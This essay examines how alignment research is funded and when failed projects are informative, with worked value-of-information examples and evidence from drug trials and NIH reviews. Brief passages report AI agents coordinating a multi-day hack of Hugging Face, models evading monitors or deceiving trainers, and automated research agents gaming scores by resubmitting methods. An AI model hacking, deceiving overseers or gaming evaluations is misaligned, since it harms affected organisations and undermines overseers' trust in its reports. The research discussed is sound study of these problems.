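# Paying for Instructive Failure in Alignment Research

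## Who funds alignment research and what counts as failure

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that conducts and funds this research, adds that the systems should avoid harmful side effects and that people should keep control of them. Some researchers adjust a model with human feedback until it behaves better. Some read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, looking for signs of deceit, and others try to reverse-engineer the computation inside the network. A few do mathematics or economics and never train a model.

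Nobody knows which of these methods will still work on much more capable systems, and most of the ambitious attempts will probably fail. The value of those failures depends on whether anyone learns from them, which depends on how the funder chose the projects, what terms it set and what it asked for at the end.

### Why success is hard to observe

Alignment researchers can rarely measure their progress as directly as a battery chemist can measure whether a new cell holds more charge, because the systems that worry them most, ones more capable than the people who oversee them, do not exist yet. Current models do provide some real cases. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update from the field's largest funder, reports that OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that a researcher whose laboratory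 is partly funded by grants helped investigate it. But researchers who find a remedy for such behaviour in today's models still have to argue that it will work in stronger ones.

The argument often rests on an assumption that could stop being true. Arb Research, a group that reviews the technical literature every year, lists the assumptions behind each approach. Reading a model's written reasoning catches bad intentions only while that reasoning reflects what the model is really doing, and further training may make it a less accurate guide. Adjusting models by feedback, which Arb Research guesses occupies more than 500 full-time staff at AI companies, depends among other things on a model failing in its first attempt to deceive its trainers. The AI company Thinking Machines describes a more immediate case in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). The safeguards a developer trains into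 an open-weight model, which anyone may download and modify, can pass every test on the day of release and then disappear when somebody else trains the model a little further.

A passed test is weaker evidence in alignment research than in most engineering, but a failed test can be stronger. If a model evades a monitor once, the monitor is not reliable, whatever later models are like. Similarly, Thinking Machines expects negative or impossibility results to help establish what tamper-resistant safeguards can achieve. Failure is weaker evidence against methods that use an AI system to assist the overseer, because they may fail today only because the assistant is not good enough yet.

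### The funders

Most of the grant money comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million it committed in August. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field compiled from 323 documented events, puts Coefficient Giving's spending on technical safety at $1.19 million in 2015 and $81.7 million at a peak in 2021.

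Only part of this money pays for alignment research in the sense above. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and does not try to align AI, received a $68 million renewal over three years. The funding for Redwood Research and Resolution comes closer. Redwood, which studies how to get useful work out of AI systems that may be working against their overseers, was given more than $70 million over two years. Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving, was given $160 million. Coefficient Giving publishes no total for alignment alone.

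The *AI safety funder bulletin* of 2026 is the best list of the other funders, but it has the same problem. It covers AI safety as a whole, and many of its figures are its author's guesses based on public statements.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1bn | Finds most grantees through its own research |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Advises large donors and recommends grants to them |
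| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Swiss nonprofit; misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in AI companies |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Supports academic research |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20M | New in 2026; plans four rounds a year |
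| Manifund | $6M | $6M | Open platform; 234 grants in 2025 |
| BlueDot Impact | none | $4M | Quick grants to people and projects starting out |

The 2026 column totals about $1.8 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. The total counts some money twice because these funders also give to one another. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving, $400 million, is higher than the funder's own because the bulletin counts all the public grants from two Coefficient Giving funds. Funders smaller than those in the table include the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000, and Thinking Machines, which grants up to $50,000 in credits for its own training service.

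The largest programme devoted to alignment by name is much smaller than any of this suggests. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts its first round at over £27 million for more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million that average roughly £450,000. That is about $36 million, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in a single month. The backers include governments, charities and AI companies. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (*Advancing independent research on AI alignment*), and CIFAR, a Canadian institute, put in $1 million for four projects that can each draw up to $165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The projects range from the design of a more easily inspected AI system at LawZero, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, to work by economists at Yale and MIT on the rules and incentives that surround an AI system once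 it is in use. It is unclear whether there will be a second round. UK AISI first said that applications would open in the summer of 2026, but according to the project's website, a similar programme that year is unlikely.

*A genealogy of AI safety* concludes that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. This can be true only of the grants its author could itemise, because those total about $335 million for 2024 through mid-2026, and Coefficient Giving alone committed more than that in 2025.

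More money may be on the way, though it is unclear how much will reach alignment research. The OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants when its head of AI resilience, Wojciech Zaremba, set out the programme in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The paper names four areas for the money, including the safety of AI models and the effect of AI on young people. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, about $112 billion at the offering price. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, notes that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and that it is not yet clear what these donors will want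 to support.

These fortunes can also shrink. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depends heavily on AI, so that a crash in the industry would cut safety funding too. Something similar happened in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave AI safety an estimated $32 million between February and August. The exchange collapsed that November, and some grantees had to return money.

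Alignment research is currently short of people to assess grants. Coefficient Giving names staff time as its main constraint. Staff with that much money to place will find it hard to work out why a project ended badly. "It didn't work" can describe several quite different events.

### Five ways for a project to fail

Suppose a team wins a grant to build a lie detector for language models, a program that reads a model's internal activity and flags when the model asserts something it represents as false. Why might the team have no working detector two years later?

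The idea may be false because models have no common internal signature of lying. In that case, the team might train several models to lie about facts they demonstrably know, run the detector on each, and find that it does no better than guessing.

The execution may have been poor. A programmer mislabelled a third of the training examples and nobody noticed, so the detector learned mostly from noise.

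Alternatively, the test could not have shown success because the team used a model that had learned its false statements as facts. The model was mistaken rather than lying, so a perfect lie detector would have flagged nothing, just as a useless one would.

A research question can also stop mattering before the work is done. The detector worked on one type of network, but by the time the team finished, developers had moved to another type that it could not read.

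Finally, the team may have run a sound experiment and found that the idea was false, but its members took jobs at AI companies before anyone wrote it up. A year later, another group could then apply for money to build the same detector.

A failed experiment gives other researchers a reason to drop an idea only if the idea was false, the experiment was sound, and they can read a report of it. A study of lie detectors can also fail for other reasons. If the data was mislabelled, the failure shows that the team made a mistake. If the model was sincerely wrong rather than lying, the failure shows researchers how not to design the next test, but it doesn't change the probability that lie detectors work. If the type of network changed, the failure may help a funder judge how long a project in this field can run. If the result was never reported, only the people involved learned from it.

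All five may read much alike in a final report, and they can occur together, since a team with bad data may also have had a bad idea. An instructive failure is one whose result should change what somebody believes and does next, and a funder who wants such failures has to be able to tell a false idea from a broken experiment. Decision theorists call the potential gain from telling them apart the value of information, meaning the expected benefit of having a result when making a later decision.

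It is no easier to tell from its history whether a whole research direction has failed. Few of the directions that *A genealogy of AI safety* follows come to a clear end. The last separate event it records for reward modelling, which means training a model of what people prefer, dates from 2017. But the technique is still used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard step in training commercial models, and papers on that rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, gave up technical research for policy and communications in 2024, though nobody had shown that the central ideas of its mathematical programme were wrong. A direction's disappearance from the record is therefore poor evidence against its ideas. The record is also uneven, since the counts reflect what the author managed to collect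 and recent years got far more attention than early ones.

### Risk, novelty and blame

Funders who ask for risky research often get research that is new but not risky. A project is risky if it has a high chance of delivering little, and new if it differs from what others have already tried. Cataloguing the odd behaviours of a model released last week is new work with hardly any risk, because a careful team will almost certainly find some. Reverse-engineering an entire network is an old goal but still a very risky one.

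UK AISI assessed applications to the Alignment Project for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. The innovation criterion rewards novelty, while feasibility, as ordinarily understood, counts against risk. A proposal that scores well on both is therefore new and very likely to work. Funding such proposals is reasonable, but a funder who wants exploratory bets, meaning grants for an untested approach made partly to find out whether it deserves more money, will not get many of them by asking for innovation.

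Another reason OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project is that it wants outside researchers to do work that would matter even if today's dominant methods fail to scale. It calls such work "uncorrelated". One more refinement of feedback training may be a safe project by itself, but if the assumption behind feedback training is wrong, all the refinements fail together, so funding fifty of them is close to making a single bet.

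Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, argues that jobs and funding in AI safety reward people for avoiding ambitious problems. He thanks those who took on such problems and got nowhere, including those whose colleagues could see at the time that the work would fail. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that it would help to know which of these bets were worth making given what people knew at the time. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center, which works mostly on theory, had pursued its programme, but thought the effort to reverse-engineer networks had probably been bad for the field because of what the same people could have done instead. Braun has a point about incentives, but funders need an answer to Shlegeris's question, because thanking everyone who took on an ambitious problem doesn't help them choose the next grant.

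Neither of them judges a researcher by how the project came out, and a simple calculation supports this approach. Suppose an excellent researcher has a 10% chance of success on each high-variance project (one with a small chance of large value and a large chance of little) and a weak researcher has a 2% chance. The excellent researcher has a 73% chance (0.9³) of failing three times in a row, and the weak one has a 94% chance (0.98³). Their records will look the same most of the time, and a funder that drops everyone with three failures will lose nearly three-quarters of its best people. The funder will learn more from how each researcher worked: whether the data were clean, whether the test could have come out the other way, how soon they noticed problems, and whom they told.

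### The conventional grant and its alternatives

Public funders usually support science through project grants, which take little account of any of this. A researcher proposes a fixed aim with a timetable and a list of deliverables. A panel of experts ranks the proposal against others, the funder pays for a few years, and the results decide whether the money continues. This arrangement makes favouritism harder and lets the public see what it paid for. It works well when a competent team can be fairly sure of finishing what it promised.

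The same terms have the opposite effect on an uncertain project. A researcher who needs a renewal has good reason to pick a problem that is sure to yield a paper, and to describe a failure as partial progress. Fixed deliverables make it awkward to stop in the first year, even if the first experiment has shown that the rest of the plan is pointless.

Schemes that tolerate failure loosen one or more of these terms. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, funds biomedical scientists for years at a time and lets them change projects. ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, lets individual programme directors largely decide which projects to fund and when to end them. These remedies differ, because a long grant to a person protects someone whose early results are poor, while a strong programme director may cut that person off early.

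Alignment funders have borrowed from both sides. The Alignment Project ran a fairly conventional competition. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board helped narrow those to 60, about 7% of the total. Unlike most panels, it had staff help shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and it offers grantees a researcher to talk to throughout. Coefficient Giving relies much more on individual judgement. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. Fast approval doesn't imply tolerance of failure, however, because a grantee who was funded quickly may still face a renewal that depends on results.

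## What a negative result is worth before the work starts

A funder has to decide on a grant before anyone knows how the project will turn out, so it can only estimate what the lessons of a failure would be worth. The best-known defence of risky grants leaves those lessons out.

### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made the case for risky grants in 2016 under the name "hits-based giving". A funder who wants to do as much good as possible should compare grants by their expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy resembles the second grant. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's support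 for agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation. One such success could outweigh a great many failures, so Open Philanthropy was willing to back work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

Under this argument, the failures themselves have no value. In Karnofsky's example, the 90% of cases in which the long shot prevents no deaths add nothing to the sum, and a funder who ignored every final report from a failed project would do just as well as one who read them all. Hits-based giving is therefore a reason to tolerate failure, but a funder has a reason to pay for it only if the result could change a later decision.

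### A pilot before a larger programme

In *How Do You Value Information?*, GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, compares this kind of spending to a couple's first long holiday. The holiday can be worth taking even if it goes badly, because the couple find out that they are unsuited before they commit to each other.

Suppose an alignment funder is considering a $20 million programme to build lie detectors for language models. Success would be worth $60 million to the funder, and failure would be worth nothing. The funder thinks the approach has a 50% chance of working, so paying for the programme outright has an expected net value of 0.5 × $60M − $20M = $10M.

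The funder could instead pay $1 million for a pilot that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the approach works or doesn't. Out of 100 such cases, the approach works in 50, and the pilot is positive in 40 of those and negative in 10. In the other 50, the pilot is negative in 40 and positive in 10. A positive pilot therefore raises the chance that the approach works to 80% (40 out of 50), and a negative one lowers it to 20% (10 out of 50).

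After a positive pilot, the programme is worth 0.8 × $60M − $20M = $28M, so the funder goes ahead. After a negative pilot, it is worth 0.2 × $60M − $20M = −$8M, so the funder stops and gets zero. The two results are equally likely, so the expected value is $14M, or $13M after subtracting the cost of the pilot.

The pilot adds an expected $4 million, all of it from negative results. After a positive result, the funder does what it would have done without a pilot. After a negative result, which happens half the time, it stops and avoids an expected loss of $8 million. In 10 of the 100 situations, stopping means abandoning an approach that would have earned the funder $40 million. In another 40, stopping saves it $20 million, so the total saved is $800 million and the total forgone is $400 million.

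The result is quite different if the pilot is right only 60% of the time.

| | Pilot right 80% of the time | Pilot right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the approach works after a positive result | 80% | 60% |
| Value of going ahead after a positive result | $28M | $16M |
| Chance the approach works after a negative result | 20% | 40% |
| Value of going ahead after a negative result | −$8M | $4M |
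| What the funder does after a negative result | Stops | Goes ahead |
| Expected value before the pilot's cost | $14M | $10M |
| Gain from the pilot | $4M | None |

A negative result from the weaker pilot makes the funder less confident, but the funder should still go ahead, so it has spent $1 million on a result that could not have changed its decision. The programme is worth funding whenever its chance of success is above one in three ($20M ÷ $60M). A pilot therefore has to be right more than two-thirds of the time for a negative result to be worth anything, and at least 70% of the time to earn back its cost.

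### How strongly a failure counts

The two pilots differ in their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a failure is if the approach is unsound than if it is sound. An unsound approach fails the better pilot 80% of the time and a sound one fails it 20% of the time, so the ratio is 4. For the weaker pilot, the rates are 60% and 40%, so the ratio is 1.5. After a failure, the funder multiplies the odds against the approach by the ratio. If the odds start even, failing the better pilot makes them 4 to 1 against, which is the 20% chance of soundness in the table. The funder stops when the odds against are worse than 2 to 1, so from even odds it stops only if the ratio is above 2.

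A failed experiment often has a lower ratio than its designers intended, because projects also fail for reasons unrelated to the idea. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the team botches the better pilot, perhaps by mislabelling its data, and that a botched pilot always comes out negative. An unsound approach would then fail 86% of the time and a sound one 44% of the time. The ratio drops from 4 to just under 2, and the funder should go ahead whatever the result, so the pilot is worth nothing. If the funder could tell which pilots were botched, it would ignore those and act on the rest, and the pilot would be worth $2.8 million before its cost.

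The funder's starting opinion matters as much as the experiment. A funder who is 80% sure the approach works will still be 50% sure after it fails the better pilot, and will go ahead anyway. A funder who gives the approach only a 20% chance would not pay for the programme without a pilot. For this funder the pilot is worth $3.2 million, all of it from the chance of a positive result, because a negative result would only confirm the decision not to spend.

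This is a problem for anyone who defends long shots on the grounds that their failures teach a lot. An idea's failure saves $20 million only if someone would otherwise have put that money into it. Exploratory bets often have no such funder, and the case for them then rests on the chance of success, as Karnofsky's argument does, unless someone more optimistic is also following the results.

GiveWell has paid for information of both sorts. Brown's *How does research affect philanthropy?* gives the worked example of a $2 million trial that could redirect $10 million a year for ten years. GiveWell puts the chance of a good enough result at 30%. The money would then go to a programme that does 11 times as much good per dollar as handing out cash, instead of one that does 10 times as much. Because that small improvement applies to $100 million, the trial itself comes out at about 12 times as good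 as cash, and all of that value comes from the chance of a positive result.

No Lean Season, which lent poor rural households in Bangladesh money to travel for seasonal work, is the opposite case. Earlier trials had found that it raised migration by 22 to 40 percentage points. A larger trial, to which GiveWell contributed $250,000, found no effect in 2017 and a rise of 12 points in 2018. The programme's estimated cost-effectiveness roughly halved and fell below GiveWell's threshold. Brown says that GiveWell would otherwise probably have given it $5 million a year. GiveWell could now spend that money on something better, so the trial's value was the difference in benefit between the two uses.

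### Other people who would act on the result

The pilot is worth more if other funders are about to make the same mistake. Suppose two others are each planning a $20 million programme on the same idea, with the same odds and payoffs. A negative result would then prevent three expected losses of $8 million each, raising the pilot's value from $4 million to $12 million. If each of the other funders has only a one-in-four chance of hearing about the result and acting on it, the value is $6 million. A sceptical funder, who would learn nothing useful from a negative result, may still have good reason to pay for the pilot if that result would change an optimist's plans.

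Drug companies act on one another's failures. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) followed projects in phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works, between 1997 and 2014. When a rival's project failed, companies using the same technology became 23% more likely to end their own. If the two drugs were also aimed at the same market, the rate more than doubled. A failure in the same market with a different technology had no effect on average, although it removed a competitor. Krieger estimates that this learning redirected over $2 billion of spending, and that without it companies would have run 3.7% more quarters of phase II trials.

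Companies might also drop similar projects around the same time because the projects share a flaw, even if no company hears about another's failure. Krieger checked for this in several ways and concluded that it did not drive the results. The study doesn't establish that the companies were right to quit, though. They also had an advantage that alignment researchers lack, because news of a failed drug trial usually comes out promptly and publicly, while an alignment team can abandon an idea without telling anyone.

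Failures may also help people choose what to try next. *The Value of Failures in Pharmaceutical R&D* compares how often later patents cite patents from different drug projects. Patents from terminated projects get fewer citations than those from drugs that reached the market, but more than patents with no clinical or preclinical information. Citations are a rough measure of learning, but this order fits the idea that a tested failure is more useful than an untested idea.

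Other people seem to learn more from unfamiliar ideas. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) finds that novel drug candidates are more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successful drugs, while incremental candidates are easier to evaluate. An alignment funder probably faces the same trade-off. The failure of an unfamiliar method could interest many people, but its likelihood ratio may be low because nobody yet knows what a competent attempt looks like.

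### Failures that share a cause

Hits-based giving relies on at least one project in the portfolio succeeding. Ten projects that each have a 10% chance of success have a 65% chance of producing at least one success if they are independent. If they all rest on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, that chance is only 10%.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about safety techniques used together. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten fail together in one case in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together in one case in ten. Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and seven general ways they might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively conclude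 that the techniques share many weaknesses. Their analysis involved no experiments, but it leads to the sensible advice that a technique with unusual weaknesses can deserve more research than a more reliable one that fails whenever the others do.

A negative result can be more valuable when it disproves an assumption that several projects share. If ten projects are building lie detectors on the assumption that language models have a common internal signature of lying, a sound test showing that they have none is relevant to funding decisions for all ten, while a failure specific to one detector is relevant only to that project. A funder should therefore usually pay for a direct test of the shared assumption before paying to refine the ten detectors.

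Repeated failures are less convincing when they share a cause. Suppose an approach starts with a 50% chance of working, and two pilots both fail, each with a likelihood ratio of 4 against it. If the pilots are independent, the ratios multiply to 16 and the chance falls to about 6%. But if both teams trained on the same mislabelled data, the second failure adds almost nothing and the chance stays near 20%. A funder who counts failures without checking for shared causes will give up on some good ideas too early.

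### Deadlines

Information is worthless if no decision is left for it to change. GiveWell points out that it may make sense to compare all five coffee shops near your office if you buy coffee every day, but not the ones near a conference you are attending for one weekend.

Alignment researchers who expect very capable AI soon are in a situation closer to the conference example. Suppose the pilot takes a year, and the funder thinks there is a 30% chance that a programme started after it would be too late to matter, while one started today would be in time. Waiting for the pilot is then worth 0.7 × $14M − $1M = $8.8M, less than the $10M from going ahead at once. On these figures, skipping the pilot is better if the chance of being too late is above about 21%.

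The funder could also start the pilot and the programme together. If the programme spends $5 million during the pilot's year, the funder can still keep the other $15 million if the result is negative, and the expected value is $10.5 million. That is slightly better than having no pilot, but only if the funder does stop after a negative result. The option to change course after an early result is also central to the economist Gustavo Manso's model of how to pay people who explore.

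Coefficient Giving confirmed its $160 million grant to Resolution, which believes that superintelligence may arrive within the next few years, only six weeks after their first conversation. Of this, $108 million is outright and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving has therefore kept some control over the total, but has not tied the $52 million to a research result.

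Resolution plans to use some of the money to find obstacles that show why alignment is hard. Such a finding would matter to developers as well as research funders. Dung and Mai argue that if safety techniques share the same weaknesses, developers should proceed more cautiously with systems that could cause a catastrophe. Developers need these findings before they deploy a system, because a proof that a method cannot work is much less useful once a deployed system relies on it.

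### Research that also speeds up AI

Some alignment work makes AI systems more useful as well as safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example, because it turned erratic text predictors into models that follow instructions. A funder who thinks that faster progress in AI is dangerous has to count the added usefulness as a drawback.

Suppose a working lie detector would also speed up AI capabilities, and the funder puts the harm at $15 million. Success is then worth $45 million instead of $60 million. The value of funding the programme outright falls from $10 million to $2.5 million, but the value of the better pilot rises from $4 million to $5.5 million. The funder needs a 44% chance of success to go ahead, so a negative result could stop the programme even if it came from the pilot that is right only 60% of the time. Negative results become more valuable as the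 programme gets closer to not being worth funding.

The harm may come whether or not the detector works, for instance if the programme produces better training tools along the way. In that case, funding the programme outright has an expected loss of $5 million, so the funder should begin only after a positive pilot. The pilot is then worth $6.5 million, or $5.5 million after its cost. But the pilot can also do harm, and $5.5 million of harm from its published methods would cancel that net gain.

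This downside is very hard to estimate, but it may arrive sooner than the benefit. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a UK AISI paper, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe that capabilities researchers can train a model, measure it on a benchmark and try again, while alignment researchers must rely on indirect signs. Developers will therefore probably notice a by-product that makes models more useful before anyone can establish that the intended result makes them safer.

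### Are the numbers invented?

One objection is that nobody knows whether a lie detector has a 50% chance of working or would be worth $60 million. A funder can choose figures that justify a grant it already wanted to make, and the calculation then makes its guess look more rigorous than it is.

Funders in other fields can base their estimates on something they can count, such as patients, but alignment funders have no equivalent. Good Ventures' *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* gives the calculation behind a grant to test atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, as a treatment for tuberculosis. It estimates that 5.5 million people might benefit and that the grant would bring the treatment forward by a year. The year is a judgement, but the 5.5 million is derived from the current number of cases.

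Some funders who use these methods claim less for them than the objection assumes. *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025) describes GiveWell's framework as one input into its decisions on research. EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach* says that grantmakers might not calculate an expected value for every grant, but that the concept helps them think about when to take a risk. GiveWell also thinks that considering the value of information is useful without a formal model, and doing so has become a substantial part of its work. In 2025, it made 18 grants, worth about $39 million, specifically to improve later funding decisions (GiveWell, *Podcast Episode 26*, 2026).

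A reviewer who rejects a proposal as too risky without giving numbers has still guessed at its odds and payoff, but nobody can see those guesses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress* (2024) reports a trial of expected-utility forecasts for science proposals, motivated partly by the known bias of ordinary federal review against riskier work.

A funder can also use the calculation without trusting its exact figures. In the lie detector example, the funder has to decide whether a failed pilot would push the chance of success below one in three, and it can do that without knowing whether the chance is now 45% or 55%. If the programme director can't describe a result that would push it that low, the funder should change the pilot or save the $1 million.

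The estimate of what success is worth is a bigger problem. A funder who thinks alignment might prevent a global catastrophe could easily value the programme at $200 million instead of $60 million. The funder would then go ahead at any chance of success above 10%, so a failed pilot that left a 20% chance would not change the decision. If success is valued highly enough, no affordable pilot could stop a project.

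Comparing the programme with doing nothing is a mistake, because the money could fund other alignment research. If $20 million of that research has an expected value of $60 million, the lie detector needs a 30% chance of working to be the better choice. A failed pilot would again redirect the money to the alternative, so the pilot would be worth $10 million. GiveWell makes this kind of comparison when it weighs a programme worth 11 times as much as cash transfers against an alternative worth 10 times as much. High stakes also raise the value of the alternatives, so they don't justify ignoring bad news about one project.

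### When AI systems run the attempts

The $1 million price for a pilot is already out of date for some kinds of research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the Claude model looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher and the strong model's best possible performance in seven days. After five more days, the agents had closed 97%. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

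By August the price had fallen further. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, not counting the computers that train the target models. They paid their human researchers $150 an hour. The agents worked on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), and proposed between 44 and 221 training methods for each. The best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, although the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas. General machine learning research is getting cheaper too. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes an automated system that improved on the best published human result in about 80% of 107 research problems, at roughly $3,800 a problem.

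Making an attempt cheaper does not make its result more informative. If the lie detector pilot cost $50,000 instead of $1 million, the funder would save $950,000, but a negative result would change its decision just as much as before. The larger benefit comes from running the pilot several times. The majority result of three independent pilots, each right 80% of the time, is right about 90% of the time, and together the pilots are worth $6.9 million before costs. Running all three would cost $3 million at the old price and $150,000 at the new one.

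That depends heavily on the attempts being independent, and a hundred failures by copies of one model may be worth little more than a few. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents with the same weights and training will tend to make the same mistakes. In the April experiment, agents that did not start from different suggestions quickly settled on similar ideas. Anthropic reports that in the August experiment, 98% of the methods proposed for sycophancy used the same published technique.

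The cost of judging the attempts has not fallen nearly as fast. Running five agents for the full 48 hours allowed in the August study would cost about $960. Having a human researcher then spend one working day reviewing each of the 221 methods proposed for sycophancy would cost about $265,000. Chen and colleagues say that the agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them. They had each agent write a short paper on its method before seeing any results, and used another AI system to compare the paper with the code. They also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including some in which agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

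Even an honest failure by an agent can be hard to interpret. When Anthropic tried the best method from the April experiment on one of its production models, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method, and thinks these limits may explain the result. If so, a good method could easily have failed too, and the likelihood ratio is low. Similarly, a method that fails after half an hour of training on a small model, the budget in the August study, may only have needed more training.

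Outsiders often cannot check for themselves. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with public code, but only 38% with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Bowkis and colleagues see a deeper problem in alignment, where many questions have no clear standard for a right answer and human judgement is unreliable. If agents are trained to satisfy human reviewers, the mistakes that remain will then be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Bowkis and colleagues compare the future role of human researchers to that of a funding body assessing its grantees' work.

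AI may also reduce the effort of judging. *LLM verification* (2025) suggests that language models may be better at reviewing work than at producing it, at least where the reviewer can settle the matter by examining the work itself. Checking still takes a lot of effort where the answer depends on outside facts. *The Verification Bottleneck* reports that AI systems caught only 21% of the errors in research manuscripts, though that figure predates the strongest current models and may already be too low.

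For alignment funders, this favours attempts whose failures a machine can check. Resolution argues that theoretical work has more sources of ground truth than experiments aimed at raising a benchmark score. A valid counterexample shows that a conjecture is false, no matter how many agents missed it or whether they shared weights. An agent's failure to find a proof shows much less. When a result matters only for what it implies about future models, a funder that saves $950,000 on the attempt should expect to spend a good part of the savings on people who can work out what the failure means.

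## Choosing proposals on which experts disagree

A funder willing to see most of its long shots fail may still fund hardly any, because its reviewers may reject them. Public funders usually rank proposals by their average score from a review panel and fund the highest until the money runs out. Scientists have long complained that this favours safe work, but until recently they had little evidence beyond anecdotes.

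### How NIH panels treat risk

The R01, the standard grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), supports a scientist's laboratory for a few years. The scientist can then ask a panel to renew the grant. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 of these grant cycles from 1980 to 2015, of which NIH renewed 45%. Risk in science has no agreed measure, so they used four, all based on the papers a grant had produced so far.

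| Measure | A grant counts as riskier if | Renewal rate, riskiest tenth against safest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Its papers range from hardly cited to very highly cited | 9.5 points lower (a 20.5% decline) |
| Disruption | Later researchers cite its most disruptive paper but not the work that paper built on | 11.1 points lower (24.4%) |
| Pivoting | Its papers combine subjects the scientist had not combined in the previous five years | 6.9 points lower (15.2%) |
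| Standing out | Its papers combine subjects that no one else funded through the same panel that year proposed to combine | 4.0 points lower (9.5%) |

Each gap comes more from a bonus for the safest grants than from a penalty for the riskiest. On disruption, for example, NIH renewed the safest tenth 8.9 points more often than grants in the middle, and the riskiest tenth only 2.2 points less often. Proposing a move away from earlier work in the original application doesn't seem to protect scientists who then make that move. They faced about the same penalty as others who changed direction.

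Nobody assigned scientists to risky or safe projects at random, so a hidden trait, such as running a disorganised laboratory, could make a scientist's results more erratic and also make renewal less likely. Azoulay and Greenblatt controlled for factors including age, past citations, earlier funding, institution and panel. They estimate that unobserved differences could explain away the results only if they mattered more than the observed ones, but they claim only a correlation. They also had no access to rejected applications, so they can't tell whether a scientist without a renewal was turned down or never applied. The sample also excludes grants that produced no papers. Some of these were probably the worst failures, so the true penalty may be larger.

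NIH rewarded novelty, however. It was more likely to renew a grant whose papers combined subjects that researchers had first put together within the previous three years, and this bonus was about as large as the penalty for risk. One explanation is that even a cautious agency has to fund new ideas, so it prefers those that are likely to work. A project that tests a new idea can be fairly low-risk. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, they contradicted decades of medical opinion, but they could look for the bacterium in patients, and Marshall could swallow some to see whether it made him ill. This supports the earlier suspicion that a funder who asks for innovation will not necessarily get risky proposals.

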